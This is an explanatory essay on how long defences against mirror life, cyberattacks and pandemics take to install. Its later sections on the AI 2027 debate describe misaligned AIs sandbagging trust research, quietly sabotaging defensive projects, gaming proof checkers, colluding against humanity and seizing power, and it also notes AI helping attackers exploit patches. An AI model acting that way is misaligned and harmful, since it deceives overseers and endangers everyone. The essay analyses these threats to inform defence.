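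Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones. Uzoigwe (2025) argues in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* that they could not produce energy properly, because the enzyme responsible turns in one direction. This seems to be a mistake, because a complete mirror image of the enzyme would turn the other way and work equally well.

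Uzoigwe's point about immunity is better. Some defences, such as the reactive chemicals that immune cells release, do not depend on handedness. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, add that mice made antibodies against a substance made of mirror amino acids in the coat of anthrax bacteria. The immune system would therefore provide some protection, but Imperiale and Casadevall doubt that it would be enough and conclude that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. Researchers can test much of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making a living mirror organism.

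At a 2025 conference on biotechnology, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a global moratorium and that several American funders have refused to support such work. The dispute over earlier steps is harder to settle. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, could help produce long-lasting medicines but would also bring mirror life closer. Ting Zhu of Westlake University, who studies mirror molecules, considers a broad moratorium premature, according to MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026).

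### Countermeasures and the case for prevention

Some existing drugs should work against mirror bacteria, because a drug molecule that is identical to its own mirror image fits a mirror target exactly as well as the ordinary one. Cooper and Sweere expect two families of antibiotics, fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides, to remain effective. But *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026) found that most of the antibiotics it modelled were ineffective. Chemists could make mirror versions of these drugs, but they would have to develop production methods and test each drug's safety. Antibiotics also normally rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria, and it might not clear mirror bacteria.

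An mRNA vaccine against mirror bacteria would fail because human cells can make only ordinary proteins from it. Vaccines that attach mirror molecules to a carrier the immune system recognises might work. Detection would need new tools because ordinary sequencing relies on natural enzymes, which cannot read mirror DNA. Air filters would trap the bacteria but cannot remove them from soil, rivers or wild animals.

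Scientists could try releasing mirror viruses that kill mirror bacteria. But as the bacteria became rare, the viruses would run out of hosts and die off first, so some bacteria would probably survive. People could protect hospitals, greenhouses and perhaps a few engineered crops. Adamala and colleagues consider it very unlikely that such measures could stop the bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems.

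Preventing mirror life is therefore much better than defending against it. A single escape could be permanent, and no defence could cover everything that needs protection. Prevention would also sacrifice little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without living mirror cells. The argument is weaker for diseases like flu, which already circulate in nature, so people need defences against them however strictly laboratories are controlled.

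Prevention still has to work against everyone capable of building such an organism. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that some people may reject the evidence of danger, trust their own containment, or imagine they could control mirror life as a weapon. They recommend early cooperation with China and open research, because secrecy could make rivals suspect a weapons programme. A misaligned AI that did not need living things would have even less reason for restraint. Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and that governments consider monitoring sales of the building blocks for mirror DNA. Such controls would hinder an attacker whom no scientific agreement could persuade.

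## How long defences take to install

Peterson and colleagues point out that programmers have known for about half a century how to build much safer computers. They think the old techniques would be adequate if people could rebuild the world's software from scratch, but the industry built nearly everything on systems that lacked them. Few companies move to a secure foundation because they would have to rewrite or give up most of the programs they use.

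Peterson and colleagues propose a "genetic takeover", a term they borrow from biology. A new system starts inside the old one, works alongside it and is useful before it is widely adopted. Once enough people rely on the new system, they can drop the old one. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way, at first by complementing them. Google's gradual move to memory-safe languages in Android is a more recent example.

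Peterson and colleagues did not expect a crisis to get better defences installed sooner. They predicted that after a major breach, frightened organisations would spend more on familiar products, because those count as best practice, and avoid unproven methods that might work better. This prediction was too pessimistic about Google, which changed programming languages without a disaster to prompt it, but few organisations have Google's engineering resources.

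### Organisations that fall behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication.

Neglecting security can be a reasonable gamble. Attacks have needed skilled people, and vulnerable organisations far outnumber them, so a small firm could expect to be overlooked. Customers also bear much of the harm from a breach and rarely get compensation. Hospitals and utilities have a further reason to delay updates, since a faulty one can interrupt a service people depend on.

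Equifax, an American credit agency with security staff, learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million people. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems. Equifax had spent two years on improvements without finishing several of the most important ones.

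AI makes more attacks worth attempting by lowering their cost. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of extorting $20,000 from a small clinic, so an attempt is worth $2,000 on average. If the attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labour, the attacker can expect to lose money. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the attack becomes profitable even though the clinic's computers haven't changed. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, which would make them less afraid of arrest.

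Late patching becomes more dangerous too, because a published patch helps attackers work out the flaw it repairs. One of the two researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model far weaker than today's, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from their public descriptions and the history of changes to the code.

However, targets that offer attackers little profit are not always safe. The WannaCry malware spread in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses but earned its makers only about $250,000 in ransoms. The clinic's poverty would not deter an attacker who wants disruption, or a misaligned AI that wants to weaken its opponents.

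Murphy and Stone base their forecast of a surge in attacks on an argument about costs, not on measurements. Some later figures fit it. *Launched*, a summary of the annual report by the industrial security company Dragos, counts 119 ransomware groups that hit industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 in 2024. Dragos does not establish how much of the increase came from AI.

### Equipment that nobody can patch

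Installing a patch in a factory or power station may mean stopping production. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, says in its guide *ICS Cybersecurity Solutions for Unsupported Operating Systems* that engineers can often upgrade an operating system only while the plant is shut down, and that some plants shut down only once every five to ten years.

Many industrial plants run software that its maker no longer supports. TXOne Networks, a security company, surveyed industrial firms in six European countries, and six in ten said that at least half of their plant systems ran old versions of Windows. The most common obstacle to replacing them, named by 54%, was that newer software would not work with old machinery. TechTarget's *51% of European OT firms hit by legacy Windows cyberattacks* (2026) reports that 55% of the 550 respondents thought protecting old systems cost less than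 replacing them. TXOne benefits from that answer because it sells such protection, but the answer is plausible for a machine that should run for another 20 years.

Dragos found that 25% of the security warnings issued for industrial equipment in 2025 came with neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk. It thought only 3% of the flaws needed immediate action, and that another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protection, such as cutting a machine off from the office network. But 81% of the company's site assessments found poor separation between office and plant networks, so many owners lack the protection that would make waiting safe.

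Governments can set deadlines for equipment they control. In February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to replace unsupported devices at the edge of their networks, such as old routers and firewalls. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies have three months to list the devices, a year to replace those already out of support, and 18 months to finish. These devices are fairly easy to replace, and the order does not bind hospitals, water companies or private firms.

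### Biodefence budgets, stockpiles and indoor air

Most American funding for medical defences against an attack goes through ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. The table combines figures, in millions of dollars, from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) and *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. It leaves out staff costs that the 2027 request moves to another budget line.

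| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA (late development of vaccines, drugs and tests) | 909 | 944 | 654 |
| Project BioShield (purchase of finished products) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 918 | 938 | 938 |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | 240 | 240 | 0 |

The President had proposed some of the same cuts for 2026, but Congress kept the money and may do so again. *House puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a House committee bill that would raise spending on BioShield and the stockpile but take $237 million from hospital preparedness. The Senate committee published its version on 16 November, more than six weeks into the financial year, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Hospitals and vaccine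 makers can hardly plan five-year projects when they may lose their funding any autumn.

Even the 2026 level is far below what federal health agencies say they need. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports their estimate that BARDA needs $13.7 billion in 2027, compared with $1.8 billion in 2026, which seems to include BioShield. The President's request for BARDA and BioShield together is about $1.4 billion, a tenth of the estimate. Agencies have an interest in high estimates, but halving this one would still leave a large gap.

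ASPR describes the stockpile as a "short-term, stopgap buffer". HSToday's *GAO*, an article about a report by Congress's auditors, puts purchases from 2015 to 2021 at nearly $5 billion, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. Those products would do little against a new virus. According to Healthcare Dive, the auditors also found that the stockpile held most of the recommended items, but often not enough of each. In February 2025, according to GAO, ASPR was still working out how to get supplies to Native American tribes in an emergency.

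Indoor air has a standard but little enforcement. In July 2023, ASHRAE, an engineering society whose standards many building codes adopt, published Standard 241 (ASHRAE, 2023), which sets minimum requirements for reducing airborne infection in homes, offices, schools and hospitals. Ryan explains in a trade magazine that the standard's designers never expected it to become law at once, because building codes set conditions that must always hold, while much of the standard concerns temporary periods of high risk. Adoption has so far been voluntary, and ASHRAE still asks policymakers to write the standard into codes in its *2026-27 Public Policy Priorities*.

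A building code that applied only to new construction would take effect slowly. If builders replace 2% of buildings a year, the code would cover about 18% of buildings after ten years. Portable filters and far-UVC lamps are faster to install because owners can add them without rebuilding the ventilation.

### How long earlier protections took

Some protections have spread through whole societies within a few years, and others have taken decades.

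| Protection | Start | Progress | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | Free automatic certificates, late 2015 | Encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox rose from about 40% to 81% by early 2020 | 4 |
| Chlorinated drinking water in the US | Jersey City, 1908 | More than 1,000 cities by 1918 | 10 |
| Earthquake-resistant hospitals in California | State law, 1994 | Hospitals must be able to keep working after an earthquake by 2030 | 36 |

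The adoption of web encryption looks slower if we count from its invention in the mid-1990s. For 20 years, a website's owner had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, then made certificates free and automatic. A few hosting companies could switch on encryption for millions of customers, and browser makers began to label unencrypted sites "not secure". By 2020, Let's Encrypt served about 190 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of roughly $3.4 million.

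Chlorination had a similar advantage, because a city could add chlorine at one treatment plant and protect everyone downstream without replacing pipes or asking residents to change their habits. Where there were no pipes, progress was much slower, and about 2.1 billion people still lacked safely managed drinking water in 2024.

Earthquake protection has no such central point. Each building needs its own engineer, and the owner pays now for a benefit that may never come. Peterson and colleagues admire codes that require owners to strengthen old buildings gradually, as they renovate, but this can be very slow. In 2015, Los Angeles gave owners seven years to strengthen wooden apartment blocks with weak ground floors, and 25 years to strengthen brittle concrete buildings.

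The fast cases were cheap, and a few organisations could make the change for everyone else. Phone and browser updates fit this pattern, as does synthesis screening, because few companies make DNA to order. Factory controllers and ventilation are more like the Californian hospitals. Their owners may act only if the law sets a deadline, though California has had to extend some of its deadlines.

### Who pays for hardening

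Most cybersecurity spending comes from organisations protecting themselves. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that worldwide spending would reach $213 billion in 2025. Little of this money reaches the volunteers who maintain shared software, or the hospitals and small towns that cannot afford specialists.

The largest new pledge came in October 2025, when the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without a firm end date. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation paid out about $7.6 million in 2024 and planned to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that by June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants.

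The $130 million is a lot for this field, though it is only about half a percent of the pledge. Not all of it is for hardening, because the programme also covers the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, wants much of the cybersecurity money to go to defenders with few resources, which is where Murphy and Stone's argument suggests it would do most good. The foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI shares, so its grants depend on the success of a company whose products add to the need for those grants. Anthropic supported Glasswing mostly with free use of its models rather than money.

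Governments can also make neglecting security more expensive. Murphy and Stone recommend setting a legal minimum standard for security, letting people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, and subsidising security audits for small firms. Regulation seems to help at industrial sites. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, regulated sites reported no fewer incidents than others but about 50% lower financial losses and fewer safety problems. Regulated sites may also be richer and better run, so regulation may not explain the whole difference.

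### How much AI can speed up installation

AI could make many of these jobs faster. It can search a network for forgotten machines, which might have saved Equifax, and it can translate old code and test patches. How much time this saves depends on how much of the job AI can do. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes

1 − s + s/k

of its former time. Suppose a plant needs 24 months to replace a control system, of which six are programming and paperwork and 18 are spent waiting for parts, a shutdown and technicians. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project still takes 18.6 months. For a software project that is 90% programming, the same AI would cut the total time by about 80%.

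Approvals lie somewhere in between. AI can prepare and read documents quickly, but volunteers in a vaccine trial still have to be exposed to the disease, and an operator may want to watch a new controller run for weeks before trusting it. Labour is also scarce. ASHRAE wants governments to expand the workforce that installs ventilation, and Murphy and Stone warn that if attacks surge, every organisation will try to hire the same few security experts at once. Capable robots would ease some of these limits, but only after they had been built.

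Cost may also hold defenders back. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the strongest AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing power. A defender may be unable to afford the best model for its whole attack surface, while an attacker can concentrate on one part of it. Cheaper models help both sides, so the problem will persist wherever the newest model finds weaknesses that cheaper ones miss.

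AI will probably shorten software projects a great deal and physical ones much less, at least until it also speeds up factories and construction. This gap matters because AI can attack software without waiting for anything to be built.

### What a delay in AI development would buy

A pause or slowdown would give defenders time, and the durations above suggest how much they could do with it. An owner with a budget and an order to obey can list old network equipment in three months and replace it in 18. At the pace of May to November 2026, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws Glasswing has already reported. If industrial plants shut down every five to ten years, at evenly spread times, only 10% to 20% of them would reach a shutdown during a one-year delay.

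Time alone would not achieve even this. Many organisations with lagging defences spend more on them only after an attack. If a delay kept attacks rare, they would see no reason to hurry and might be no better prepared when it ended. A delay is much more useful if governments announce deadlines at the start and fund the organisations that could not otherwise meet them.

Slowing AI development would also hurt defenders, because it would postpone better tools for finding flaws, writing proofs and designing vaccines while attackers kept using the models they already have. Giving defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces this harm, but it gives them only months if rival developers keep going. A water company that has to wait for its next shutdown to install defences needs years, which only a slowdown covering all the leading developers could provide.

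## Defence when the attacker is the more capable AI

Even a long slowdown may end with an AI more capable than anything on the defenders' side. The most detailed debate about that situation began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. At publication, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In the "race" ending, one of the story's two, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone.

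### How the "race" scenario ends

In October 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, have evidence that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. The story then runs as follows:

1. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.
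2. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals. It could attempt a coup in late 2027, but people might still switch it off, so it works through ordinary politics.
3. In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each warn their own military about the other side's new weapons. Both countries let AIs run special industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.
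4. In 2029, the two countries make peace and replace both AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1. Their leaders believe it will serve everyone, but the two AIs have designed it to serve their own goals.
5. Consensus-1 waits while its power grows. Poverty ends, most diseases become curable, and people trust it more every week.
6. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

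### Buterin's reply

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but for the sake of argument he accepts most of the AI 2027 scenario and disputes its last step. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though AI 2027 predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings. His calculations for these measures were too optimistic for the most contagious diseases, but this argument depends only on defences improving along with attacks.

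Buterin also expects secure code to favour the defender in the end. An attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding bugs will find many, but if everyone has one, developers will run it before they release a program and leave the attacker nothing to find. He thinks bugs will survive where people's intentions are hard to state exactly, and in unimportant programs where companies would rather add features. Neither exception covers whether an outsider can take control of a system that keeps people alive.

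He also argues that if millions of superintelligent copies cannot write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the authors imagine. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but it does not establish that the AI writing the code will try to make it secure.

Buterin's third argument is that defences can deter an AI even if they don't guarantee that people would win. Suppose total victory is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attack is worth 0, and its present position is worth v. Attacking is better than keeping that position only if the chance of success is greater than v. An AI that already has 90% of what it wants would need a better than 90% chance of success to justify attacking, while one that expects people to delete it next week might attack at almost any odds.

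Consensus-1 is in the first position, but it also has a third option, to wait until its chances improve. Deterrence may therefore only postpone an attack. The delay helps people if they strengthen their defences in the meantime, but giving the AI more power during that time hurts them.

Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker does not control them all.
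- The attacker cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- The attacker does not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence.

Buterin thinks the first is uncertain, because governments might all come to depend on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir, or might combine local and open-source technology. For the third, he wants a less centralised internet and personal AIs that warn people about manipulation. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's own phone, is an early example. If everything important happens within one election cycle, politicians, officials and programmers need such tools most, and he considers reaching them more realistic than reaching everyone.

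### Whether the AI would build defences against itself

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly rival AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, but the "race" ending of AI 2027 has no friendly rival. He imagines that the leading companies buy, join or crush their competitors, and that nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. As a result, the only AIs able to invent advanced defences want those defences to fail.

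He does not expect them to refuse openly. They could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop a takeover. He compares this with OpenAI today. Outside experts could list ten good ways to keep the company from gaining unaccountable power, and he expects it would be pursuing none of them. Few people would treat that as proof of bad intentions, because there is no consensus about what the company should do.

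The AI researcher Tom Davidson suggests a test for sabotage. The company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for their own 50. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence that the AI is deliberately holding back, and the company can train it to stop. Davidson doubts that a company would go to this much trouble, but he is more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

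The test takes little enough effort to be worth running, but the results would often be inconclusive. Suppose an honest AI typically leaves out 10 of the experts' 50 ideas. A hostile AI that leaves out those 10 and also leaves out the two most important would look almost the same. It would have more trouble hiding its neglect of a defence that experts already understand, such as respirators or memory-safe languages.

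Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, argues that the result depends on how many people apply pressure. He says a few non-profits could not make OpenAI reform itself, but the government and most of civil society together probably could. He thinks a whole company demanding defences from its AI would be more like the second case. Kokotajlo accepts that this would be different, but he had pictured leaders who trust the AI and a few junior employees who don't. So they disagree at least as much about how companies behave as about what the AI could hide.

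The alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that an AI could also build the right defence badly. This is risky for the AI if people can measure the result themselves, as when they test a filter with a particle counter that no AI designed. Research into whether AIs are trustworthy is much harder to judge. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 does most of this research properly and sabotages only the small part that might expose it. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some of these tasks, which suggests it had been using its abilities to do them badly. The company's leaders consider the evidence inconclusive and carry on.

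Thane Ruthenis argues that people could not trust any tool a superintelligence gave them for checking its conduct, even one that came with a mathematical proof. The AI would exploit bugs in the proof checker or people's misunderstandings of what the tool does. Running several independent checkers reduces the danger from bugs but not from misunderstandings. His conclusion is too sweeping for simple claims, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory, because people can understand the claim and use checkers they built beforehand. His argument is much stronger for a claim like "this AI will keep its promises", which nobody knows how to write as a theorem.

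### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson replies that six months is short, because building defences across a country and an AI takeover would both take years.

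A six-month lead can matter much more in research than in construction. By mid-2028 in the story, Agent-5's copies have done a century's worth of thinking in six months, so a rival on the same path six months behind would be missing a century of ideas. The robot economy takes roughly a year to double, so the leader would have only about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as many factories as the rival. If the doubling time fell to one month, the leader would have 64 times (2^6) as many.

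Davidson's reply is therefore convincing for filters and factories, at least until robots multiply much faster. It is weak for software, where an attacker can use a new idea immediately. Equipment installed before the AI becomes more capable also keeps some of its value, since an attacker's greater intelligence does not reduce the number of particles a filter catches.

Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's essay, doubts that people will build defences in advance. He asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He says even Covid did not end laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone start a massive programme of defence. People have been slow to install expensive protections, which supports his view, although web encryption spread quickly without a catastrophe. Buterin's best answer is that AI will make protections much cheaper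 to install, but people would need an AI they can trust to do the work.

### Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate

Several AIs of similar strength offer little protection if they join forces. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would work together to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Demski adds that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so if one AI is misaligned, the others may be too.

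A commenter called GideonF suggests that people could offer one of the conspiring AIs more than its allies would. One of three misaligned AIs might help humanity defeat the other two in return for 80% of all future resources, when an equal split among the AIs would give it only a third. Assuming that either alliance would be certain to win and that the other AIs would certainly keep their word, it should accept if it thinks people are more than 42% likely to keep theirs, because 42% of 80% is about a third.

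Davidson thinks people have an advantage in such bargaining. They can make promises through courts and other institutions that they want to preserve anyway, while an AI that is lying and breaking laws gives its accomplices little reason to trust it. A single informer could also expose the plot. An AI whose desire for more resources fades as it gets richer might accept far less than 80%.

Finnveden supports trying this, but he thinks people would probably not make a large offer even if it would prevent a takeover. They may also be unable to tell which AI is lying when each accuses the others. Ruthenis considers any such deal worthless, because people could not enforce it and the superintelligence would betray them once it no longer needed them.

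*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures, 2026) describes a scenario with a closer race than the same organisation's earlier *AI 2027*. OpenBrain leads two American rivals by only a month, and one of them builds a trustworthy AI, Elara-3. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy forms an alliance with China's misaligned AI. Neither can win alone, so each has a reason to keep the bargain. The US government later shuts Agent-4 down, but copies survive abroad and offer their services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen accept.

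The two AIs still estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they negotiate with Elara-3. Humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of space. This outcome fits Finnveden's expectation that misaligned AIs would cooperate and Buterin's expectation that a high chance of failure would deter them. But it is only a story, and its author assumed alignment is somewhat easier than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo finds it a little too optimistic, but says similar events often occur in the exercises his group runs.

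### Attacks that nobody planned for

Buterin discusses defences against biological weapons, hacking and persuasion one by one. Demski objects that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that people can think of. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* similarly argues that if an attacker can win in one field that is enough for a takeover, strong defences everywhere else are useless. Buterin admits that his biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, which *AI 2027* predicts will exist from 2029. But he doubts that such drones could bring a sudden, clean victory.

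Air filters and proofs of memory safety can stop attacks that nobody has imagined in detail, but they do nothing against an entirely different kind of attack. Demski's objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to all defences, so it doesn't help people choose between them. It is more useful to ask what an attack would have to achieve, whatever method the AI chose.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

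In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes how he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a collapse of civilisation did not qualify. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

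| Route | What the AI would need | RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The ability to launch the 12,000 or more warheads of nine countries | A cataclysm, but some people would probably survive |
| Pathogens | A combination that kills nearly everyone infected, rapid worldwide spread, and a way to reach people who isolate themselves | A plausible extinction threat, but immensely difficult |
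| Climate change | Industrial production of a few hundred megatons of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, hidden from international monitors | Could make the Earth uninhabitable, but immensely difficult |

Killing the last survivors is the hardest part of causing human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles.

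The team concluded that to succeed by any route, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and keep going after society collapsed. The team recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever attacked.

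The study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but an AI could take power without killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about a thousand people in a country of nearly nine million. An AI that ruled the survivors could do whatever it wanted with them and take as long as it liked.

RAND's four requirements also fit *AI 2027* closely. Consensus-1 has a motive, factories, human helpers and a robot economy that no longer needs people. The two groups agree fairly well on what an AI would need to cause human extinction, but differ on how likely it is to acquire those things.

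According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 international safety report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, and would need access to real-world systems. People can give an AI that access even if it is bad at breaking in.

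### Power that people hand over

Most of the "race" ending of AI 2027 requires no break-in. Agent-5 gives better advice than any human, and nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. AI 2027 does not assume that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because many officials already believe that Agent-5 is safe and are more worried about China.

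Defensive work can itself give an AI power. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity because it does the job better than people do. The company has therefore given the AI it should fear most control over the system meant to contain it. Any organisation that can secure its network only with an AI's help faces a smaller version of this problem.

The law may also limit the defence. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* considers what defensive AIs could legally do. A security company's AI could do little outside its clients' computers. An AI police force could act only within its own country and after a crime, so it would have no grounds to stop a hostile AI that never broke a law. An AI army that acted abroad could start a war. A hostile AI could ignore all these limits, though a defender would have public trust and the authorities' cooperation.

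Control of the military is the hardest case for Buterin's argument. Kokotajlo argues that an unhackable power grid would not save France from a huge robot army built in America and China. Buterin's first condition is meant to prevent one AI from commanding such an army, and Finnveden suggests having different companies' AIs run different units. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could divide control this way but expects it not to, because doing so would slow the race with China, leaders who already trusted their AI would see little reason for it, and the AI would lobby against it.

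Putting robots under separate commanders is not enough to keep them from a hostile AI if they share a supplier. According to a RAND paper, millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. A city might own its police robots and still lose control of them all if one company can change their software remotely. Local control therefore has to include the right to inspect and refuse updates.

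People could also lose power without any hostile plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gradually erode human influence over the systems that run society, even without a sudden jump in its abilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and highlights one in which AI comes to run society without people challenging it. People are likely to resist if AI makes them poorer, but less likely to in a world like that of *AI 2027*, where those who lose their jobs receive a luxurious income.

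The best protection against this route is to limit an AI's authority in advance, for example by letting its permissions expire and regularly practising work without it. The more useful the AI becomes, the more work is lost in each hour without it. A company or army that keeps these limits will be tempted to drop them when a rival does.

### Armour the sheep or hunt the wolves

Buterin wants defence to focus more on making potential victims harder to hurt ("armor the sheep"), for example with filters and secure software, and less on finding and stopping attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). At its extreme, the second approach requires one dominant power to watch everyone. He objects that rival countries would not accept such a power, and that a hostile AI could capture its surveillance system and use it to attack.

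Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is feasible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the world might tolerate weak misaligned AIs but not one stronger than all other AIs, so he wants international regulation of AGI development. The comparison with murder suggests acting early, since police can catch murderers only because the police are stronger.

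Stopping a hostile AI after it has spread around the world looks unpromising. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and using specialised AI to hunt down the hostile one. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports Vermeer's finding that none is reliable and that they could have catastrophic side effects, including nuclear retaliation.

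Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, also doubts that hardening will be enough. He argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack can be easier than defence and people would not trust the good ones enough. He thinks the only feasible options may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct.

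Buterin and Kokotajlo agree more than their slogans suggest. Both think more time would help, and neither wants to rely entirely on building one dominant AI and hoping it is benevolent. Both think blanket hostility to open-source AI could be dangerous. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, and notes that the technology that secures chips would also help inspectors enforce the treaty. He worries most about armed forces, which he expects to demand exemptions.

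### The facts that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about four facts, none of which anyone can yet settle.

| Question | What would favour Buterin | What would favour Kokotajlo | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead is the strongest AI? | Weeks, or a few months | Six months or more | *AI 2027* put rival companies 3 to 9 months behind; AI Futures put the closest ones a month behind in its 2026 scenario |
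| How many AIs are independent? | Several, with different goals and flaws | One, or several that cooperate against people | Several companies compete, but with similar methods and data |
| Can people trust a defensive AI? | They can check its work or its loyalty | It can sabotage defences unnoticed | They can check some products, such as filters and proofs, but not yet an AI's loyalty |
| How much time is there? | Decades | A few years | Forecasts vary widely |

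The close race among AI companies has made Buterin's assumption of a small lead more plausible than it seemed when *AI 2027* appeared. But whether any advanced AI can be trusted matters more than the size of the lead. If none can, a second AI a month behind the first is another possible attacker, and people can rely only on defences they can check themselves.
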